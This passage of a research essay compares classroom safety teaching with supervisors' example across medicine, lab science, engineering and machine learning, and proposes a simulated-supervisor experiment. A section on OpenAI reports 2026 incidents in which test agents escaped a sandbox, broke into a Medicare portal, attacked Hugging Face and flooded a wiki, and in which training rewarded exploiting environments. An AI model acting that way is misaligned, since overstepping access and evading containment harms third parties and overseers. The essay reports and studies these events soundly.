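| Raemer and colleagues | Workshop on speaking up or class on resuscitation | 71 practising anaesthetists | No significant difference |
| Friedman and colleagues, 2017 | Training in challenging a supervisor or in general teamwork | Anaesthesia residents | Better performance after training in challenging |

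The experiments by Barzallo Salazar and Raemer can't tell us whether changing how the senior behaves works better than training the junior, even though only the first appeared to work. The participants were at different stages of their careers and faced different problems, and the researchers measured different things. The experiment with the surgeon also compared two extremes, a surgeon who invited opinions and one who forbade questions. An equivalent test of training would compare an excellent course with one that taught students never to contradict a surgeon, but Raemer's team compared a short workshop with no workshop.

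It is also much easier to script a senior's behavior than to change it. The surgeon in the experiment was encouraging whenever his script required it, but attendings sent on a course may not behave differently afterwards. If all of a hospital's attendings behaved like the surgeon in his discouraging script, and a course made one in five of them behave as he did in the encouraging one, the share of students who spoke up would rise by about 10 points on average, a fifth of the 52-point difference between the scripts. A gain that small would have been hard to detect in a trial the size of Raemer's.

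A fair comparison would vary both the training and the surgeon in the same experiment. Researchers could randomly assign students to training in speaking up or an unrelated class, and then to assist an encouraging or a discouraging surgeon. With these four groups, they could measure both effects on the same scale. If each group had about 50 students, 200 in all, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 20 points from either the training or the surgeon.

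The researchers would need far more students to find out whether a discouraging surgeon cancels the benefit of training, because they would be comparing two uncertain estimates, one for each surgeon. If training raised speaking up by 20 points under the encouraging surgeon and by nothing under the discouraging one, they would need about 200 students in each of the four groups, or 800 altogether, for the same chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times as many people as in any trial in the table, so several medical schools would probably have to run the study together.

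## Research ethics courses, mentors and engineering degrees

A doctoral student in chemistry is in much the same position as a medical student on a ward. The university teaches her the safety rules, and then she works under a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs the laboratory. *Safe Science* (2014), a National Academies report on academic chemistry in the United States, notes that students depend on the investigator's grants for their income and education, which makes safety concerns hard to raise. A doctoral student may also have the same supervisor for five years, while a medical student usually has a new attending within weeks. The National Academies also warn that training based on lists of rules may teach compliance without creating a culture of safety.

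### Supervisors and injuries

A survey of laboratory workers links supervisors' conduct to injuries, an outcome missing from most of the medical research. According to a University of California press release, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), Schroeder and colleagues analysed answers from 991 people in American academic laboratories. Among junior researchers, 72 per cent of those whose principal investigator did not actively support safety had witnessed or experienced three or more major injuries, compared with 36 per cent of those whose principal investigator actively checked that work was safe (an odds ratio of about 4.6). Researchers were also more likely to wear lab coats and eye protection if the principal investigator was involved in safety.

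Schroeder called the link "not necessarily causal". Someone who has been burned may rate her supervisor lower afterwards, and several members of one laboratory can all report the same accident. The figures of 72 and 36 per cent are also surprisingly high. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* describes a survey of 2,400 scientists in which only 30 per cent had witnessed an injury that needed medical attention. The higher figures may therefore cover only a subgroup or include fairly minor injuries.

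In the survey that AIChE describes, 25 to 38 per cent of people involved in an accident or injury did not tell the principal investigator. A supervisor could therefore sincerely believe that a dangerous laboratory was safe. The University of Maryland (2021) tried to detect such differences in perception by surveying 81 principal investigators and 143 other researchers and comparing the two groups' answers. It asked, for example, whether the principal investigator puts safety ahead of results or leaves out rules that seem less important. This is a good way to test the first of the four claims, that contrary norms are present, because it uses both supervisors' and juniors' accounts. The survey can't show whether juniors would leave out the same rules in a laboratory of their own.

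*From Survey to Action* (2026) reports a newer survey of 245 laboratory workers at a large American university. Fifty-two per cent classed their laboratory as moderate or high risk, yet 96 per cent called it safe. The researchers take this as a sign that people had come to see the risks as normal, but a laboratory that handles carcinogens carefully can be both hazardous and safe. If people got used to danger over time, those with more years in laboratories should have been more likely to call theirs safe. The researchers found no such association, nor one with the amount of safety training, but only about ten people called their laboratory unsafe, so the survey was unlikely to detect either.

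### Courses and mentors in biomedical research

A study in research ethics is a closer counterpart to the medical survey that measured training and role-modelling together. Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...*, used a 2002 survey of scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The survey drew replies from 1,479 of the 4,160 early-career scientists sampled and 1,768 of the 3,600 midcareer scientists (adjusted response rates of 43 and 52 per cent). They reported their ethics training, the kinds of mentoring they had received, and their own conduct in eight categories of problematic behaviour.

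| | Early-career scientists | Midcareer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics training | Higher odds of problems with data | Lower odds of problems with policy, use of funds and cutting corners, among those taught both in separate courses and within other teaching |
| Mentoring | Lower odds of misbehaviour with mentoring on ethics, on research or on personal matters; higher odds with mentoring on finances or professional survival | Lower odds of problems with policy, with mentoring on ethics |

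The unexpected association, between training and data problems, could be due to chance. Eight categories and two career stages give each type of training 16 chances to show an association. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one would appear even if the training had no effect. Training may also have taught early-career scientists to recognise a problem in something they had done, such as dropping an awkward data point, so that they admitted to more problems even though their conduct was no worse.

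Two news articles went further than the data. The headline of Lab Online's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) implies causation, although Anderson says in the article that instruction had "little effect on attitudes or subsequent misconduct". The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* (2008) cites an *Academic Medicine* study, apparently this one, as evidence that mentors have little influence, but the finding the article describes is about courses.

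The results on mentoring fit the idea that an informal curriculum teaches both good and bad lessons. A mentor who explains how to survive in the profession may also teach which rules people ignore. But a scientist whose grant is about to run out needs such advice more and is also more tempted to cut corners, so the advice may not be the cause.

Among midcareer scientists, training was associated with less misbehaviour in three categories, and ethics mentoring with less in only one. This count is a crude comparison, but it does not support the third claim, that example outweighs teaching. Mentoring is also an imperfect measure of example, since a scientist can learn bad habits from a supervisor who never gives advice.

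In 2012 Donald Kornfeld judged that surveys had not shown that training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) changes behaviour, and he recommended concentrating on better mentoring. The US Office of Research Integrity reports his view in *Has RCR training worked*. Kornfeld may be right, but Anderson's evidence for mentoring comes from the same questionnaire as her evidence on courses and has the same weaknesses.

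### What engineering students came to value less

The sociologist Erin Cech followed the same engineering students through their degrees, which the medical comparisons between year groups could not do. Her *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) covers 326 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College, more than half of them at MIT. She told the National Society of Professional Engineers, in its *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), that she had questioned students when they arrived and again in their third or fourth year. She questioned those who went into engineering jobs a third time, 18 months after graduation. All four of her measures of concern for public welfare fell significantly.

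An earlier paper, *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), gives average scores for 245 students from the same project. The first three rows of the table show how important students thought each item was to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row combines their ratings of how important four things were to them personally, such as improving society and helping people in need. The paper is inconsistent about whether the scale for this last row went up to 4 or 5.

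| | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

Professional and ethical responsibilities, the item closest to safety, fell least and was still above 4. The larger falls are harder to interpret because the question asked how much each item matters to a successful career. A student who learns from a summer job that employers seldom reward an interest in how people use machines may rate it lower without caring about it any less. The measure of personal values avoids this problem, but it fell by only 0.18. Within it, the importance of improving society fell by 0.08 and that of promoting racial understanding by 0.39, so much of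 the decline had little to do with engineering safety.

Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement", which she thinks rests on three beliefs:

- Social and political questions are irrelevant to "real" engineering.
- Technical skills are separate from social skills and worth more.
- People succeed through talent and effort, so existing social arrangements are fair.

The oceanographer Mirjam Glessmer quotes Cech's argument at length in *Currently reading Cech (2014) "Culture of disengagement in engineering education?"* (2025). Cech doubts that adding lectures on social justice will do much while students keep receiving "subtle messages" that such matters are unimportant. Hafferty and Franks made a similar argument about ethics teaching in medicine. But the messages Cech describes come largely from the students' own technical courses, through the problems lecturers set and what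 they leave out. Her study is therefore evidence about a hidden curriculum within the classroom, and it does not compare the classroom with the workplace.

To test her explanation, Cech asked students how much their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues, policy and a broad education. Students who reported more emphasis in their first year showed smaller declines later. She describes this relationship as causal, but the statistics don't establish that, since students who care about ethics may notice more of it in lectures. The models explained only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how much students changed, and emphasis had no significant association with the change in professional and ethical responsibilities.

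The comparison between schools also fits her explanation poorly. *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, a summary of the 2014 article, notes that the four schools differed in how strongly they emphasised these matters but that their students' beliefs differed little. If emphasis were the main cause, students at the schools that stressed public welfare should have stayed more concerned about it. Smith was the one exception. In Cech's regression, its students later rated professional and ethical responsibilities about half a point higher than MIT students did, though only about 47 of the 326 students were at Smith.

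Emphasis may not be enough, partly because students also want other engineers to accept them. Researchers interviewed 26 students at two programmes focused on public welfare and found that the students had trouble defending their identities as engineers and justifying the value of non-technical work.

The most serious gap in Cech's study is that it included no students from other subjects, so the decline it found may only reflect people becoming less idealistic between 18 and 22. UMBC, a university in Maryland, quotes Cech as accepting that young adults in general may grow more cynical, but replying that engineering schools should worry if they don't counteract this. That is a fair point about what schools should do, but it means giving up the claim that engineering education caused the decline. The decline is also not universal. When other researchers questioned engineering students at five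 institutions between 2012 and 2014, most showed no significant change in their sense of social responsibility, while 23 per cent became less committed and 20 per cent more.

Cech's design comes closer than most of the medical research to testing the second claim, that trainees take on the norms around them. Her third survey bears on the fourth claim, that the effect lasts. Among graduates in engineering jobs, concern had not recovered. But they had moved from one engineering culture into another, so they may have been responding to their employers. Following graduates who left engineering would help to separate the effect of employers from any lasting effect of the degree.

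### Engineers who remember being taught

Ten years later, Cech found much more encouraging evidence about teaching. In *Learning to Prioritize the Public Good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) asked a representative sample of practising American engineers where, if anywhere, they had been trained in their responsibilities to the public. Those trained in engineering classes were more likely to understand these responsibilities, to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on something that concerned them. Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college made comparatively little difference. Nearly a third of the engineers had received no such training.

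In the University of Michigan's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), Cech suggests that students learn that public welfare matters to the job when the courses for their major include it. She also thinks companies have reasons not to offer training that would lead engineers to question their work. In the same study, 17 per cent of engineers said an ethical concern had made them think about leaving.

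The survey compared formal training in the classroom with formal training at work, so its results don't show that engineers learn more in the classroom than they do from the workplace as a whole. An engineer might forget her employer's ethics seminar and still learn a great deal from a manager who hides a bad test result. To compare formal teaching with the example managers set, Cech and Finelli would also have had to ask engineers what they saw their managers do.

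Engineers who already cared about the public may also have chosen more of these classes, or remembered them better. Training could also lead more engineers to act by helping them notice ethical problems, even if it didn't give them more courage to act on those problems. If 40 per cent of trained engineers and 20 per cent of untrained engineers noticed a problem, and half of those who noticed in each group acted, then 20 per cent of trained engineers would act, compared with 10 per cent of untrained engineers.

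Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape...*, studied willingness to report problems by giving each of 120 engineers one of four dilemmas, chosen at random. Engineers who had received public welfare responsibility training as undergraduates were less likely to feel uncomfortable about reporting the problem or to think that colleagues might respect them less for it. The study did not randomly assign the training, so the difference may come from the kind of engineer who gets it.

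### Better or worse than in medicine

Engineering classes seem to work at least as well as safety courses in medicine. Residents with formal safety training were no more likely than others to say they would speak up, whereas engineers with training reported taking more action, often years after the training. Research ethics courses have a weaker record, with some evaluations finding modest benefits, some finding none, and others finding negative effects.

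Part of the contrast may come from what researchers asked. Cech and Finelli asked engineers whether they had noticed problems and done something about them, while Anderson and colleagues asked scientists to admit to problems in their own conduct. A course that only made people better at recognising ethical problems could increase both kinds of report, and so appear to succeed with the engineers and fail with the scientists.

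Where the teaching takes place may matter as well. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes adding short ethics modules to existing computer science courses at Harvard. The team found it important that the computer science lecturer attended the ethics session and that the assignment counted towards the grade. A senior's example and the marking scheme are ordinary means of a hidden curriculum, and the team used both to support the formal one. More than 80 per cent of students in every course found the sessions interesting, but the evaluation did not cover what they did later.

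Doctoral programmes could provide a better test than any of these surveys. In many American life science programmes, new students work in several laboratories for a few weeks each before choosing a supervisor. A university could teach half of the students a serious safety course before these rotations and the rest afterwards, and assign everyone's first laboratory at random. Observers could record who wears eye protection in the first laboratory, and whether those who worked under a careless supervisor start wearing it again in the second.

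## Whether the same could happen in machine learning laboratories

Brief searches found no published study that compares classroom safety teaching with laboratory norms in machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a study may still exist. The available evidence is mainly interviews, an analysis of influential papers, a workshop summary and descriptions of a few courses. Most of it dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is a better guide to how laboratories worked then than to how they work in 2026.

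### What students could learn from papers and supervisors

Doctoral students in machine learning learn research mainly by doing it alongside a supervisor and a few other students. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2019 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Participants thought that many students had only their supervisor and fellow students as "exemplars and tutors". Supervisors may be too busy to explain how good science works, so students infer it from the papers they read and the reviews they receive. They may conclude that a paper gets accepted only if it beats the best existing score.

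The same summary describes habits that a student could pick up this way. Researchers leave out datasets on which their method did badly, show only flattering examples, or compare a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one. Students have a practical reason to do the same, because how many papers they get accepted affects when they graduate and what jobs they can get.

These are opinions from people who chose to attend a workshop on the field's shortcomings, and nobody measured how common the habits were. Some participants also said they had finished a doctorate without taking a class in research methods or the philosophy of science. Like many of the medical trainees, researchers may be picking up bad habits in the laboratory because they were never taught good ones, rather than unlearning what they were taught.

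Published papers are easier to count than the habits of a laboratory. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It recorded which qualities each paper presented as desirable in its abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion.

| | Share of the 100 papers |
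|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Made no mention of a need in society | 68% |
| Made no mention of possible negative effects | 98% |

A student who treats these papers as examples to follow will learn to report performance and leave out possible harm. But we don't know what the researchers discussed before publishing, and a paper on a faster way to multiply matrices may have had no obvious harm to discuss. The papers also predate efforts to change the convention, such as NeurIPS's requirement that every submission include a section on its wider impact, which it later replaced with a checklist.

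Birhane and colleagues can show which values appear in print but not whether students adopt them. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) describes a way to find such values in far more papers and a plan to check whether they vary with a researcher's seniority. Following the same researchers from their first paper to their tenth would be even more useful, although they may write what reviewers want without believing it.

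### Everybody thinks somebody else has checked

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. They asked about the unintended consequences of research, such as a language model spreading abuse. All 20 thought researchers should consider these consequences throughout a project, but none did so unless something prompted them, such as a grant application. Ten said they did not spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

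These researchers resemble the graduating medical students who valued safety but rarely reported errors, though their reasons were different. They mostly lacked a method for predicting consequences, and they felt they had to publish quickly. One said he didn't want to stop and think when he could keep going and get results. They seldom described a senior who had told them to keep quiet.

Several junior researchers relied on their supervisors to spot problems. One student assumed that supervisors already knew what could go wrong, because people who spend long enough in the field "get to know those norms implicitly". Meanwhile, some of the professors believed that students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses. Other researchers relied on their university's ethics committee, but under American rules these committees must protect a study's participants and should not consider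 its long-term effects on society.

A project can therefore go ahead without anyone having looked for dangers, even if nobody was afraid, careless or copying a bad example. The closest parallel is the nurses in Hofling's study who trusted the doctor's dose. A friendlier supervisor wouldn't solve the problem unless the student also learned that the supervisor hadn't checked.

The interviews include good examples too. One student's supervisor turned down a research idea because people could misuse it. An assistant professor said that a student had drawn on an ethics class to point out serious ethical issues the professor had missed. Classroom teaching influenced the workplace in that laboratory at least, but one case can't show how often this happens. Also, only nine of the 20 interviewees worked mainly in artificial intelligence (AI).

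### What ethics courses have tried

An Oxford doctoral programme in health data science tried to bring supervisors into its ethics teaching. Yuan, Vanea and colleagues (2020) explain in *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* that students take three lecture courses on ethics and data governance, then assess the ethical impact of each of their first-year projects. Halfway through the second year, students present an ethical assessment of their own doctoral research to their supervisors and classmates.

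A supervisor who has heard a student describe the risks of her project can't easily claim later that nobody raised them. The student also gets to discuss those risks when doing so is part of the course and doesn't look like a challenge. But if the supervisor looks bored throughout, the student may learn that the exercise is a formality. Yuan and colleagues say they will have to wait and see whether students behave differently afterwards. Their main evidence is the reflections of two students, who wrote the paper with two of the people responsible for the teaching, and Jackson would have expected such reflections to be favourable.

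Forgetting can also be mistaken for the influence of a bad laboratory. When Grosz and colleagues taught ethics alongside computer science at Harvard, they repeatedly saw committed students lose sight of ethical questions as soon as they began a technical design task. No supervisor had discouraged these students, and they were still on the course. If the same students later ignored safety in a laboratory, an investigator might blame the laboratory for a lapse caused simply by working on a difficult programming problem.

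Other evaluations end too early to show whether the effects of teaching last. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, had students explore a public collection of cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, and write up a case that was missing from it. The students better understood how serious such harms can be afterwards, but they answered the final questionnaire within three days of the class. The course, on AI and society, was optional, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most students.

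In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), several members of a panel of journal editors wanted supervisors and senior colleagues to model responsible use of AI tools, and one also favoured a course or short orientation for new students. Their advice was about writing and publishing papers, and they had not tested whether either measure works.

### What one company did with bad news

Students also learn from companies. Authors with corporate affiliations contributed to 24 per cent of the papers from 2008 and 2009 that Birhane and colleagues analysed, and to 55 per cent of those from 2018 and 2019. All 20 researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues had worked or collaborated with industry. Companies still differ from university research groups, since employees have managers and salaries rather than supervisors and theses, and a company may have commercial or legal reasons for secrecy. *What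 We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews about five years of research on how companies try to develop AI responsibly, and reports both progress and persistent problems.

In 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave its staff and the rest of the field two very different examples of how to respond to an error. One involved an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps on its own) that OpenAI was testing internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

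OpenAI's security team searched billions of past agent runs and had documented the incident by 12 August. The company told the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said this had taken "way too long". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

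The delay was 83 days, but OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of them. The remaining 29 days are the relevant ones for judging how readily the company discloses its errors. The Australian government was not quick either. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The other example is what OpenAI published after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI said that it was important to share the lessons, and on 26 August it released a technical report on the attack. It had also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings the same day as OpenAI's report, in *Brief independent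 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's report contained embarrassing admissions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed in late May that models were escaping their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An attending who described her own missed warnings at a morbidity and mortality conference would set a similar example.

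OpenAI's openness had limits. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. After that disclosure, OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole matter quiet. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside review. Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the review period as 7 to 13 July, and a later article in Fortune (2026) adds that the review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

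OpenAI had also kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents wrote thousands of posts on a little-used German wiki. It acknowledged the incident in September, a day after outside researchers published their account, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company says the industry doesn't yet have a clear standard for reporting such incidents.

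Nobody has shown what junior staff learned from this. They might have learned that the company publishes its mistakes, or that it does so only once outsiders know about them. The events inside the company in May matter more for the comparison with hospitals. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* states that teams failed to raise alarms when they saw the agents misbehaving. The teams may have been afraid to interrupt, grown used to agents escaping, or not known whom to tell, and each problem would need a different remedy. Interviews with those involved could help separate these explanations. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to be able to interview staff.

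### Where the comparison with hospitals holds

The supervisor who judges a doctoral student's work is usually also an author of her papers. If the student finds a flaw in an evaluation, a test of how well or how safely a model performs, both of them may lose a publication. An attending who stops before operating on the wrong knee loses nothing comparable. Mentoring has been linked to research misconduct in other sciences, which suggests that supervision can matter, but this conflict of interest could keep a student quiet even under a kind supervisor.

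In the earlier worked example, a student on the mild ward who had taken the course spoke up because her expected gain of 1.2 was larger than her expected loss of 0.96. Suppose she also loses a paper worth 3 on the same scale if she is right and the supervisor listens. The chance of this is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, so it adds 0.36 to her expected loss. The total is now 1.32, which is more than her expected gain, so she stays silent even though the supervisor is no harsher.

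She has some protection that a medical student lacks. She can usually take a day to check her suspicion and ask a colleague, while a student in an operating room may have seconds. Access to colleagues may also have helped the nurses in the second telephone experiment. Anonymous reviewers outside the laboratory will also read her paper, though they are not a dependable safeguard. Sodhani and colleagues cite an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS conference which suggested that if the conference had repeated its review, it would have rejected most of the papers it accepted.

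It can also be harder to say what counts as an error. A tenfold overdose is wrong on every ward, but two competent researchers may disagree about whether to publish a model that someone could misuse. A student who raises that question is challenging her supervisor's judgment. But if she finds that the questions used to test a model were also in its training data, she has a fact that anyone can check. The model may have memorised the answers, so its score is unreliable. She can also appeal to the value the field places on quantitative evidence, which most influential papers present as a virtue. Results about one kind of concern may therefore not apply to the other, much as residents' willingness to challenge an attending depended on what he had done wrong.

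A student also needs somewhere to take a problem if her supervisor won't listen. Most hospitals in the medical studies had an incident reporting system, though trainees seldom used it. The AI Incident Database is public and had more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents by 2023, but it collects harms and near misses from AI already in use. It isn't designed for a student who suspects that a paper due next week is wrong. Reporting other people's systems to it also doesn't give her practice in questioning the supervisor who will write her a reference.

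Correcting a published paper can also be difficult. Two of the researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues had discovered harmful consequences after publication. They were willing to add a warning, but found that they would have had to retract the paper or contribute substantial new work. Participants at the NeurIPS workshop proposed that researchers write retrospectives, frank notes on the faults of their own earlier papers. Some worried that this would damage junior researchers' careers and suggested that senior researchers go first. A hospital that wants residents to report errors could likewise have its senior doctors report their own first.

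Harm is usually easier to see in a hospital than in a machine learning laboratory, because a patient bleeds or stops breathing in front of the people responsible. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007), an essay on research ethics, observed that faulty computer science may have less obvious effects than failures in medicine. Its author had met full professors who saw no need to train doctoral students in research ethics. One researcher in the 2023 interviews had worked on a computer vision project that he thought made it easier for an intelligence agency to spy on people, but he would probably never meet anyone it had affected. Treating shortcuts as normal is likely to be more dangerous in a field where researchers so rarely see the injuries.

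On the other hand, laboratories can keep records of their computer runs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through old runs, which a hospital can't do with a ward round. If a laboratory keeps its logs and somebody reads them, it may discover problems that nobody noticed at the time. Machine learning laboratories are therefore better places than hospitals to study silence, because investigators can sometimes establish what was on a researcher's screen when she decided to say nothing.

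### A test with a simulated supervisor

Researchers could adapt the surgeon experiment for machine learning without losing much realism, since a student would work at a computer in both the experiment and a real laboratory. They could randomly assign students to a safety course or to an equally long class on an unrelated subject, such as writing faster code. A few weeks later, each student would join what seems to be a small research project, run by an actor playing the supervisor. The students should agree beforehand to take part in a study that may involve some deception, and learn the truth afterwards.

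The student would finish a table of results showing how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. Some of the test questions would also be in the chatbot's training data, which would make it look safer than it is. She would have to open both the test file and the training file, so she would have a fair chance of noticing the overlap. The supervisor would follow one of two scripts, again chosen at random. In one, he asks her to tell him about anything that looks wrong. In the other, he remarks that people worry too much about evaluations and that he'd like the table by five o'clock. He should not tell her to save her questions, as the discouraging surgeon did.

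A student would count as speaking up if she told the supervisor about the overlap before handing in the table. The researchers would also record whether she mentioned it in a footnote or reported it through the department's anonymous form. Afterwards, someone else would ask her privately whether she trusts the results. If she noticed the overlap and says in private that it matters, but told nobody, she was probably afraid or thought it wasn't her place. A student who never noticed it needed better technical teaching. If the dismissive supervisor makes students who noticed the overlap consider it less important, even in private, he has started to change their standards as well as their behaviour.

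The number of students needed depends on how large a difference the researchers hope to find. A common choice is to accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and to require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 per cent power. If a and b are the shares of students who speak up in two groups of equal size, and m is the average of a and b, each group needs about

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (a − b)²

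For 30 and 50 per cent, this is (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.04, or about 93 people.

| Shares who speak up in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 82% | 14 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |

Twenty-eight students may be too few, because ordinary supervisors may differ much less than the surgeon's two scripts, which produced the difference in the first row. With 14 students in each group, researchers would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 50 per cent. If they found nothing, they could easily conclude, wrongly, that supervisors don't matter.

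Planning for 93 is safer. Because each student is assigned both a course and a supervisor, four groups of 47 students, 188 in all, would be enough for both comparisons. Finding out whether a dismissive supervisor cancels the benefit of the course would again take about 800 students.

Teaching the course in classes would raise the number of students needed, because students in the same class share a teacher and talk to one another. If classes had 20 students and 2 per cent of the variation in speaking up were between classes, the researchers would need 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, times as many students to compare the courses, about 260 instead of 188. Few departments have that many new doctoral students in a year, so several universities would have to take part.

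For a fair comparison, the supervisors' scripts and the course should both be realistic. The researchers could ask doctoral students at other universities to describe recent meetings about doubtful results, then base the scripts on what supervisors commonly said. The course should be one that a department could teach.

The experiment would probably still underestimate how much students fear a real supervisor, because the actor can't delay anyone's degree. It would also last only an afternoon, far less than the years a doctorate takes. A second session a month later with a neutral supervisor, as suggested for the surgeon experiment, would at least show whether any silence persisted.

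To study longer effects, researchers could ask new doctoral students for permission to examine their code over several years. They could see whether each student checks for overlap between training and test data before joining a laboratory, while working there, and after moving to another one. The study would need laboratories whose senior members differ in how often they make this check. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) concerns ethics in computer science students' job searches, and students choose their laboratories just as they choose employers. Researchers would therefore need the records from before students joined to tell whether a careless laboratory had changed its students or attracted careless ones.
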